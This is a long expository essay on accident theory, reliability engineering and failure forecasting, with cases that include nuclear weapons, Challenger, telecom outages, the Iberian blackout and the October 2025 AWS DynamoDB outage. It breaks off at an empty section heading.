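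Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group, and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced such habits to five practices in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. Three are for anticipation. Staff pay constant attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations and watch the work closely as it happens. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary published by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day". The other two are for containment, which means keeping trouble small once it has started. Staff develop the ability to recover and improvise, and in a crisis they let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

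If organisations can do all five, it seems they need not choose between anticipation and resilience, and this is the most convincing version of that claim. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, checks the settings to prevent a known kind of crash, then relies on a sailor to stop the landing if something else goes wrong.

However, part of the disagreement disappears only because "anticipation" has changed meaning. According to *Review-Managing the Unexpected* (2018), the first three practices help people detect weak signals of something that has already begun. This is early detection rather than prevention, and advocates of fast response already favour it.

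Doing both also takes time and people, so organisations still have to choose between them when budgets are tight. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training period the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These are totals, not rates per flight, and the Navy also introduced angled decks and better landing systems over that period. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from the crews' habits.

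### Nuclear weapons and the helicopters over Iraq

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-misses in the American nuclear weapons system. The organisations running that system had as much reason as any to put safety first. But according to Perrow's summary, Sagan found that their training was often ineffective and that they frequently failed to learn from accidents. Units protected their own interests, and production pressure and "macho" values took priority over safety. Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained the cases better than the high-reliability account.

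He also argued that backups and safety devices could themselves contribute to accidents. Suppose each of two seals fails once in 1,000 flights. If they fail independently, both will fail once in a million flights. But if whatever breaks one also breaks the other, both will fail once in 1,000, and the second seal makes people more confident without making the flight safer. Something similar happened to the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, according to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The failure of one seal led to the failure of its backup, which had helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather was safe.

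Leveson and colleagues pointed out that Sagan's near-misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its many safeguards worked. Nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, but that record doesn't show which explanation is right either. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, there would be a 55% chance of getting through 60 years without one. To tell luck from good design, researchers would have to work out how many safeguards were still intact when each incident ended, and whether one fault could have defeated them all.

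Sagan's evidence is stronger against the high-reliability researchers' account of how organisations learn. An organisation that hides or misreads its near-misses isn't paying constant attention to small failures, even if its safeguards happen to hold.

Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* examines a case in which the safeguards failed. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighter pilots had challenged the helicopters by radio and flown past to inspect them. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. The publisher's description, quoted by Surfing Complexity, calls the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization".

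Snook traced it to many small mistakes and wrong assumptions by individuals, teams and whole organisations. Perrow saw this as an extension of his own theory, and wrote that the hundreds of remedies adopted afterwards were largely irrelevant. The case shows that an operation can run smoothly for over 1,000 sorties without being safe.

It fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling less well. There had been no recent enemy action, so the pilots could probably have flown past again or waited for more information. They did not use this slack, apparently because they were already sure what they had seen. Giving people more time to respond helps only if something makes them doubt their first explanation. Weick and Sutcliffe's advice to distrust simple explanations is aimed at this problem, but it is hard to follow when the explanation seems obvious.

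### How many accidents fit Perrow's theory?

In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory covers only a tiny category of accidents, that its concepts are too vague, and that parts of it appear to be wrong. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he also challenged Perrow's technological explanation of Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example. The ignored warning from Davis-Besse supports that challenge.

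Perrow conceded much of the first point. He wrote that four disasters were not system accidents: the *Challenger* explosion, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed at least 4,000 people in India. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and all four disasters were "clearly avoidable". Several of the most famous disasters after his book therefore support the case for anticipation more than his own theory.

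Good evidence also supports the second point. Rochlin and colleagues had cited Bhopal and Chernobyl as accidents that met Perrow's criteria. If careful readers of the theory classify the same disasters differently from its inventor, other people will struggle to apply it.

Perrow's policy advice may be justified even if his theory explains few accidents. He argued that companies often fail to prevent avoidable accidents because they face pressure to produce more, investigators tend to blame operators, and the public bears much of the cost. He also cited a US government calculation that American plants had released chemicals 17 times in 20 years in quantities that could have caused another Bhopal, but the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as a crowded neighbourhood downwind, happened to be missing. Wanting to close or move such plants because their owners cannot be trusted to run them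 well is reasonable, but that argument is about incentives and has little to do with complexity. Hopkins similarly objected that attempts to add group interests and power to Perrow's theory replaced it with a different one.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson, whose work led to STPA, and her colleagues argued that Perrow and his critics had both confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Reactors of the Chernobyl type were unsafe despite a calculated time between failures of 10,000 years.

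The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows how reliable parts can cause an accident. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash. Adding a second copy of each part would not have saved it, because the legs, the software and the engines all worked as intended.

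Leveson and colleagues also compared Perrow's classification with the accident record. He had placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most vulnerable systems, although airlines have very few accidents for the amount they fly. Mining looked safer in his classification but has always been dangerous. The comparison is not entirely fair to Perrow, because he was predicting system accidents and accepted that most mining accidents come from the failure of a single component. But Leveson and colleagues noted that these two types of accident differ only in whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence of failures, which people usually decide afterwards.

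Perrow himself admitted a related problem in a footnote. He might have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, which would make his theory partly circular.

Leveson and colleagues argue that the high-reliability researchers also misjudged coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when crews could delay flights in bad weather. These organisations may therefore have avoided accidents because they had more slack than a nuclear plant, whatever their culture.

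The researchers had also picked organisations because they had good records. Without studying similar organisations with bad records, nobody can tell which habits explain the good records. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, later acknowledged that the units they studied were parts of larger organisations and not necessarily representative.

The sailor's power to stop flights is also harder to copy than it looks. Leveson and colleagues pointed out that using this power can only make the system safer. A plane that abandons its landing at sea usually has empty sky around it, but at a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to planes taking off from another runway. Local judgement works best when people have a simple action that is almost always safe, and engineers usually have to create that action in advance.

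### Testing a system before it has an accident

To refute Perrow, researchers would have to grade many plants for complexity and coupling without knowing their accident records, and then find that the complex, tightly coupled ones had no more system accidents than the rest. Serious accidents are too rare for this test. If complex, tightly coupled plants each had one every 1,000 years on average and the others one every 2,000, following 200 of each for five years would produce about one accident in the first group and perhaps none in the second, so researchers would need to count smaller accidents too. Perrow reported that Wolf and Berniker had tried to measure complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry in 1999, and that their results supported his theory. Because their study compares plants within one industry, it is better evidence than another famous disaster.

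His own early forecast was less useful as a test. In 1981 he expected about 16 more serious nuclear accidents or near-accidents in the United States within five years. He did not define a near-accident exactly, so a supporter and a critic could arrive at different counts.

The high-reliability account is even harder to refute if "high-reliability" just means having few accidents. When such an organisation has a disaster, its admirers can say that it must have stopped following the five practices. A proper test would choose some organisations that follow the practices and others that don't, all doing equally dangerous work, and then track their accidents. If the two groups had similar accident rates, we could not credit the practices with preventing accidents.

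Perrow's two dimensions suggest what to examine in a system, although neither theory gives a score above which a system is too dangerous to run. Engineers can measure how long a fault takes to spread and compare that time with how long people need to understand and stop it. They can also look for resources that many parts share, such as Waymo's remote operators.

Leveson and colleagues' point about the sailor suggests also checking whether people can always put the system into a safe state. On a carrier they can usually stop the flights. Waymo's cars could stop too, but a stopped car might block an ambulance.

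## What forecasters of failure have got right and wrong

How much effort to put into anticipating failures depends on how well people can predict them. Forecasters have been much better at naming kinds of failure and estimating how often parts will break than at describing a particular failure in a whole system before it happens.

### The Verizon predictions

On 14 January 2026, millions of Verizon's customers lost mobile service for at least ten hours. The next day, in *Verizon outage report predictions*, Hochstein (2026) predicted that the official report would cite planned maintenance and saturation, and would blame engineers for breaking a documented procedure. He was not a network expert and reasoned only from earlier outages.

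Surfing Complexity describes four outages that Hochstein links to maintenance. In 2022, engineers at the Canadian company Rogers removed a filter during a planned upgrade, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the core routers within minutes. In February 2024, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment during routine night maintenance. In September 2025, the Australian company Optus was upgrading a firewall when about 75% of emergency calls from the affected regions began failing, a problem that lasted almost 14 hours. The fourth case was an earlier Verizon outage, and Hochstein's only evidence that it involved maintenance was a Reddit post.

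Neither Verizon nor its regulator appears to have published enough detail about the cause to check the predictions. Verizon apologised on its website without giving a cause. Two days after the outage, the House Committee on Homeland Security complained in its *Letter to Verizon* (2026) that the company had not sufficiently explained the outage. Verizon then called it a "software issue" and promised a full review, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by ‘Software Issue’* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, opened an inquiry. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026), it asked the public about the outage's effects, especially on emergency calls, but named no cause.

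A software issue could come from planned maintenance, but also from an old bug in code that nobody had touched for months. The telecoms analyst Roger Entner guessed that a minor software update had probably gone wrong in the middle of the day, according to PhoneArena's *The Verizon outage reveals the end of five-nine network reliability*. If he was right and the update was planned, Hochstein's first prediction was correct.

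Verizon's older outages are mixed evidence. The FCC's *Incident Report* (2021) on an internet outage that January describes a new traffic filter that overloaded routers, which fits both maintenance and saturation. Three months later, about 4.8 million mobile users in Southern California may have lost service for over four hours, and the FCC's *Incident Report* on that outage attributes it to a hardware failure in a switch. Finding maintenance in four cases out of four is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because there would be a 5% chance of that even if maintenance played a part in only 47% of major telecom outages.

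Even a correct prediction about maintenance would help an operator very little. Suppose a telephone company makes 5,000 planned changes a year and one of them causes a major outage. Someone who blames maintenance after each outage will always be right, but the chance that any given change will cause one is only 1 in 5,000. Optus had successfully upgraded 15 of its 18 firewalls when the next upgrade went wrong.

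The prediction about saturation is more useful because it suggests what to prepare for. AT&T took about two hours to reverse its faulty change but at least 12 to restore service fully, because the systems that register phones on the network were overwhelmed, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. A company that expects this can arrange for phones to reconnect in batches, whatever causes the next outage. But this prediction is also the hardest to get wrong, because Hochstein would have counted saturation whether it spread the failure or only slowed the recovery. He wrote that he is more surprised when saturation doesn't appear.

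His prediction about blame was more about the investigators than the network. He based it on the Optus and AT&T reports, and noted that the Rogers report had not blamed the operators. If the prediction comes true, it will support Cook's complaint about how people explain accidents, but it won't help anyone prevent accidents.

### Predicting which parts will fail

Forecasts about individual parts have a better record. A cloud company owns thousands of nearly identical disks, memory modules and processors, sees many of them fail, and can measure their temperature and error counts before they do. Engineers judge these forecasts by their precision (the share of warnings that were right) and their recall (the share of failures that got a warning).

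*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses to predict failures in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Every 20 minutes, the system checks for signs such as overheating, unusual power use and memory errors. When it issues a warning, engineers move work off the suspect machine and test the hardware. In one month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, it issued 50 warnings about one type of memory failure, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. ByteDance keeps the total number of these failures confidential, so outsiders don't know what share of them the system predicted.

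The researchers did publish both measures for an earlier test on 313 GPUs. Precision ranged from 22% to 67% across four types of fault, and recall from 33% to 80%. The system typically gave between 17 and 36 hours' notice of the faults it caught, long enough to move the work elsewhere. But some of these figures come from very few cases. The 67% precision was for a type of memory error that seems to have occurred only six times in the test. The system issued three warnings and two were right, so four of the six errors came without warning. A competing method caught all six but raised 121 false alarms.

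False alarms can do more harm than the failures they are meant to prevent. Moving a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) usually causes no interruption, but sometimes the only way is to shut it down and restart it elsewhere. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) calculates the share of interruptions avoided as:

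interruptions avoided = (1 − share of moves that interrupt / precision) × recall

Suppose 100 machines are going to fail, each running one customer's program, and moving a program interrupts it one time in ten. A predictor with 50% recall catches 50 of the failures. If its precision is also 50%, it flags 100 machines, and moving their programs causes ten interruptions. With the 50 missed failures, that makes 60 interruptions, compared with 100 without prediction. If its precision is 5%, it flags 1,000 machines and the moves cause 100 interruptions, so the total is 150, which is worse than waiting for the machines to fail.

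Predictions can also get worse because people act on them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, studied more than 500,000 records from servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They retrained their models each week on the latest data, but the average score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78% to 57% within about a month. They argue that this happened because engineers move work off suspect servers, after which nobody can tell whether those servers would have failed. If the company records them all as failures, the next model is trained to treat the previous model's false alarms as real failures. Changes in Azure's hardware and software may account for part of the decline, though the scores also fell on disk data from two other companies.

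The same problem made Klein's prevented incidents hard to check. A company can avoid it by leaving a random sample of the suspect machines alone and counting how many fail, but some customers will then suffer failures that the company could have prevented.

Prediction has proved worth using. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, reports that a system Microsoft has run since 2024 reduced reboots by over 36%. The system combines prediction with detection, automatic moves of workloads and faster repairs, so prediction accounts for only part of the reduction. It mainly covers hardware such as solid-state drives, along with some software problems.

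Hardware faults are easier to predict than other failures. At ByteDance, 46% of the recorded faults were in software, and the researchers selected four types of GPU fault partly because these gave measurable signs beforehand. Waymo's jam involved no worn part that could have been measured. Prediction of this kind therefore supports anticipation for components, but it provides little evidence about emergent failures.

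### Reactors and the space shuttle

Engineers also estimate failure rates for whole systems that have rarely or never failed. In a probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, they list the chains of events that could lead to an accident, estimate a probability for each step and combine the results. If a pipe breaks once in 100 years and the backup cooling fails one time in 1,000, both will happen about once in 100,000 years, provided the two are independent.

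The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear power, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study examined two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core melt in that time. Five large power reactors have had core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

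It is hard to say how badly this reflects on the study. One tsunami caused all three reactor failures at Fukushima, so it may be fairer to count three accidents than five. If the true average were one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more would be 8%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from those of the plants in the study. The United States has had one core melt in about 4,500 reactor-years, and at a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one would be 20%. The American record fits the estimate reasonably well, but the worldwide record suggests that the estimate was too low for reactors in general.

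The study did better at identifying the likely kinds of accident. It found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. All three contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1978, before that accident, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis had urged the regulator to make more use of such findings. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error.

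The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that on the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in every 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million on the managers' estimate and 39% on the engineers'. The record rules out the managers' estimate but cannot confirm the engineers', because a true risk of 1 in 50 or 1 in 150 would also fit. The risk also changed over time, and NASA later estimated that it had been nearer 1 in 10 on the earliest flights.

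NASA's managers could have known that their figure was implausible before *Challenger* flew. According to Feynman, the launch site's safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about one in 24. Extra care might have made failures several times rarer, but for the managers' figure to be right, they had to be about 4,000 times rarer. The crude failure rate of similar rockets was a much better guide than an official estimate that wasn't based on observed failures.

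### Epstein's defence of risk assessment

Epstein, a risk analyst who has worked on the shuttle's engine software, defends probabilistic risk assessment in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, even though he calls its numerical results "highly suspect". He complains that assessments of nuclear plants have grown too large for anyone to review, and that they treat human actions in questionable ways. He thinks the value lies in building the model, arguing about its assumptions and trying out strange scenarios, and that analysts could still learn from this if they used colours in place of numbers.

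Epstein is most concerned with what he calls unexampled events. These include shocks that nobody had thought of, unlucky combinations of ordinary things, and events that analysts considered but dismissed as too improbable to matter. He argues that an accident in a well-tested system is especially likely to be one of these, because the operators have already dealt with the familiar problems.

His main evidence is a study of software by his colleague Herbert Hecht. In well-tested programs, code that seldom ran failed more often than code that ran all the time, much as Yuan and colleagues later found with error handlers. Every program that failed when three rare events coincided also failed, perhaps less severely, when only two did, and three-quarters of those that failed with two also failed with one. Testers could therefore have found most of the weaknesses without trying every set of three.

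Epstein argues that better maintenance can make a larger share of failures severe, which is easily misread as a claim that careful operators have more disasters. Suppose a plant has 99 minor failures and one severe failure in a decade, and better maintenance then eliminates 98 of the minor ones. There is still only one severe failure, but it is now half of the total. Operators should therefore react differently to the first sign of trouble. When most alarms came from minor faults, the usual procedure would probably work. Now there is an even chance that they are facing something the procedure doesn't cover.

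He therefore wants dangerous plants to have a second group who question the model and imagine what it omits, alongside those who follow the rules. He admits he doesn't know whether the two cultures can coexist. This is a reasonable defence of the activity, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether 1 in 100,000 is safe enough, because that decision depends on the number. If the benefit comes from thinking through scenarios, STPA offers much of it without probabilities.

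### How much failure-free running can prove

Engineers might hope to avoid such estimates by running a system for a long time and seeing whether it fails. Simple arithmetic limits what they can learn this way. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is used, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need so many successes that a system with that failure rate would have had only a 5% chance of producing them:

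(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 uses without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they can't claim a lower rate with the same confidence from the test alone. The same calculation applies to hours of running.

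| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | about 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | about 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | about 340,000 years |

The last row matters because aviation regulators use one in a billion flight hours as the benchmark for failures that would destroy an airliner. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could demonstrate such reliability in software by testing it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year with a different argument. They showed that if engineers know only that a program has run for a given time without failing, it has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

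Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a century to accumulate three billion hours, and the test would put passengers at risk. Engineers can also have several teams write the same program independently, then use the output that most versions agree on. This helps only if the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli said engineers cannot assume. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent.

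The limit matters only for systems where even one failure in many years would be unacceptable, and most online services are not like that. Google gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a target of 99.99%. Supporting that target takes 30,000 successful requests, which the service can accumulate in about 17 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change, so strictly, engineers who release a new version have to start counting again. Rogers made a version of this mistake before its 2022 outage. It first rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk, then lowered the rating to "low" after the earlier phases went well, because its formula reduced the risk score for past success. Five successes in a row rule out only a failure rate above 45%, and they were even weaker evidence about the sixth phase, which involved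 a different kind of change. Optus's 15 successful firewall upgrades ruled out a failure rate above 18%.

A proof can rule out some faults altogether without testing, but Butler and Finelli's result should make people suspicious of any extremely low failure rate claimed for a new and complicated system. Nobody can have observed such a rate, so it must depend on assumptions about the design.

### The Iberian blackout

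Specific failures of whole systems are the hardest to predict, and confident statements that none is coming have been no more reliable. On 9 April 2025 Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's electricity grid, wrote on X that there was no risk of a blackout and that it guaranteed the supply. At 12:33 on 28 April, the grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal.

The company's parent, Redeia, had been less confident in its annual report in February. It warned investors that generators might disconnect because so much renewable power lacked the technical ability to respond to disturbances. Generators did disconnect on a large scale in April, but Redeia had not given a date or described the mechanism that investigators later found.

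That mechanism was a chain reaction of rising voltage. Power stations disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of those that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. European investigators described it as the first blackout of this kind on the continent. The Spanish government's report in June 2025 found that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage that day. One of the ten conventional power stations scheduled to help had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. The company blamed power stations that it said had not controlled voltage as the rules required.

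One blackout does not usually prove a forecast wrong. If Red Eléctrica had put the risk at 1 in 1,000 for the year, it might have been right but unlucky. Instead it said there was no risk, which a single blackout could disprove. The company's two statements also show how easily people can find a prediction to suit them afterwards. A critic can quote the February warning as evidence that the company knew, and a sceptic about forecasting can quote the April assurance as evidence that the experts had no idea.

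### Sandpiles and the sizes of blackouts

Some theorists think that large blackouts are unpredictable for a deeper reason. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model of a sandpile. A computer drops grains one at a time onto random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may make them topple too. Grains pushed past the edge fall off. At first most grains cause no toppling, but the pile builds up to a state where the next grain may move a few others or set off an avalanche across the whole grid. The physicists called this self-organised criticality, because the pile reaches its critical state without anyone adjusting it.

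The sizes of the avalanches follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size makes an avalanche rarer by the same factor. A forecaster who has watched the pile for long enough can say how often large avalanches will occur. But large and small avalanches both start with a single grain, so watching that grain fall gives no clue to how big the avalanche will be.

The engineers Ian Dobson and Benjamin Carreras and their colleagues argued that power grids behave similarly. Demand grows and pushes equipment closer to its limits, which makes a blackout more likely. After a blackout, companies strengthen the lines that failed, and demand then grows to use the new capacity. This resembles the law of stretched systems that Hochstein cites. In records of North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, large blackouts were much more common than they would be if failures were independent, and blackout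 sizes roughly followed a power law.

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested that pattern more strictly in 2009, using 211 American blackouts. A power law in which blackouts ten times as large are about 20 times as rare was plausible for those that affected more than about 230,000 customers. Under that law, a region that has 20 blackouts a decade affecting over 300,000 customers should expect about one a decade affecting over three million. But other curves fitted the data about as well, and they can imply very different rates for blackouts larger than any on record.

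Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that careful design can also produce a power law, so even a perfect one would not prove that grids organise themselves like sandpiles. When engineers protect a system against the disturbances they expect, common events do little damage but rare ones can do a great deal. If grids fail for this reason, planners could reduce the largest failures by changing what they protect against, whereas Dobson and colleagues' theory suggests that growing demand would use up much of the improvement.

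The sandpile's toppling rule involves no chance, so someone who knew the height of every square could calculate which squares would start a large avalanche if a grain fell there. Only the position of the next grain is random. Similarly, grid operators know a good deal about the state of their network, and they routinely simulate the loss of each major line or power station to check that the rest would cope. They cannot simulate every combination of losses, and their models may omit something important, such as how generators react to high voltage. Still, they can often tell that the grid is in a dangerous state, which is enough to justify buying reserve power for the afternoon, even if they cannot predict what will disturb the grid or when a blackout will come.

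### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. In one experiment, students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff gave one group no information about how the war ended and told each of the other four groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

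| Outcome | Average probability from students told no outcome | Average probability from students told this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students thought the account had pointed towards whichever outcome they believed had happened. The evidence in the account cannot explain this, since all the groups read the same text and most had been given a false ending. Students also gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they had been told. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained.

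People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. They later asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. An engineer who says after an outage that she always expected it may be sincerely mistaken.

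Many later studies have repeated the finding, though the effect is moderate. A 2004 analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. In the Gurkha experiment, knowing the outcome raised the probability people gave it by between 15 and 23 percentage points. Hindsight can therefore make a possible failure look probable, but some failures that look foreseeable may have been foreseeable at the time.

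The experiments suggest a way to test such claims. A company could give engineers the design documents of ten services, one of which later failed, as they stood before the incident. It would ask them to list the most serious weaknesses without telling them which service failed or how. If most of the engineers name the weakness that caused the outage, people like them could have foreseen the failure. If they name 50 others first, the reviewers who called the failure obvious were probably relying on hindsight.

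Warnings written before the event are also good evidence, because knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced them. Michelson's report on reactor cooling and Smith's advice about overwhelmed remote assistants are two examples. But people choose which warnings to quote after the event, and among 1,000 forecasts a few will come true by luck. To judge how seriously to take a source's next warning, a company also has to count the source's earlier warnings that came to nothing. ByteDance can do this for its GPU alerts because engineers check each one within two days. Few organisations keep a similar count of the warnings their own engineers write.

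## Could the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025 have been found beforehand?

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia began to disrupt thousands of companies and millions of people. The risk analysts CyberCube estimated that insured losses could reach $581 million, according to CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’*. Amazon published a detailed account, one of its engineers later explained the fault at a conference, and two outsiders rebuilt it in a model checker. These accounts make the outage a good case for examining what people could have found in advance.

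### How the database lost its address

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs connect to it by name, and DNS, the internet's directory, turns the name into a numerical address. In each region, hundreds of load balancers spread requests across the database's servers, so the correct list of addresses keeps changing.

Amazon automated the updates, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three other programs, called Enactors, each copy the plan into DNS. They run in separate groups of data centres, so the updates continue if one group fails.

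Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team gave more detail in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Only one Enactor at a time can change a given name, while the others wait and try again. With plan numbers like the made-up ones on Howard's slides, the failure went as follows:

1. One Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use, which it is. The Enactor then fails several times in a row to get its turn, and falls behind.
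2. The Planner writes many newer plans. A second Enactor quickly applies plan 145 to all of DynamoDB's names.
3. The delayed Enactor gets its turn at the main name. It doesn't repeat its check, so it replaces plan 145 with plan 110.
4. The second Enactor runs its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deletes plan 110, which is now in use.

The name then led to no address. This was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in an unlucky order.

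The next plan should have restored the address quickly. But every update also saved the plan in use, so that operators could roll back to it. That plan no longer existed, and the Enactors' code could not handle its absence, so every further update failed and the system could not repair itself. Howard said the outage would otherwise have been large but brief.

### From a missing address to a day of disruption

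| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM, 19 October | DynamoDB's main address disappears |
| 12:26 AM, 20 October | Engineers have traced the problem to DNS |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the address records |
| 5:28 AM | New virtual machines begin to start again |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic health-check failovers |
| 2:20 PM | The disruption ends, by AWS's later report |
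| 3:01 PM | All services are back to normal, by Amazon's same-day statement |

The 12:26 AM figure comes from the statement Amazon issued that day, while its later report gives 12:38 AM. The two finishing times differ because the last of the main disruptions ended at 2:20 PM, when Amazon's services for running containers (packaged programs) recovered, and Amazon declared every service normal at 3:01 PM. But some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, did not have all their systems back until 4:05 AM the next day.

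Amazon detected the outage almost immediately but took longer to diagnose it. Howard said the responsible team received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly at the cause, but it was lost among the others, which took engineers 15 minutes to sort through. Many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken. The DNS records also had long random names, which tired people found hard to read in the middle of the night.

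By 5:38 AM, engineers had turned off the DNS automation in every Amazon region. They could do this before they knew exactly what the race condition was, because they knew it could happen in other regions and DynamoDB could run for a while without DNS updates.

The original fault was over by 2:25 AM, after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Disruption continued for almost 12 more hours because the fault had also affected the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. That system holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it has to renew every few minutes. It needs the DynamoDB database to do this, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines already running carried on, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

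When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. Suppose the system can complete 100 leases a second, and an attempt expires after five minutes. If 60,000 servers need leases and the system works on them all equally, each lease takes ten minutes, so every attempt expires half-finished. If engineers let in 20,000 servers at a time, each batch takes 200 seconds and all three finish within ten minutes.

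Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies before they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system at 4:14 AM. The restarts cleared the queues, and every server had a lease by 5:28 AM.

This created another backlog, since each new virtual machine needs network settings before anyone can reach it. Amazon's load balancing service regularly checks its machines and removes any that fail. It was now checking new machines before their settings had arrived, so healthy machines were removed and then returned when they passed the next check, sometimes repeatedly. These changes overloaded the checking system, which began taking whole groups of machines out of service. Errors started at 5:30 AM, Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and engineers stopped it at 9:36 AM by switching off the automatic failovers.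 This secondary fault lasted over four hours, longer than the DNS fault that started the outage.

### Two reconstructions of the race

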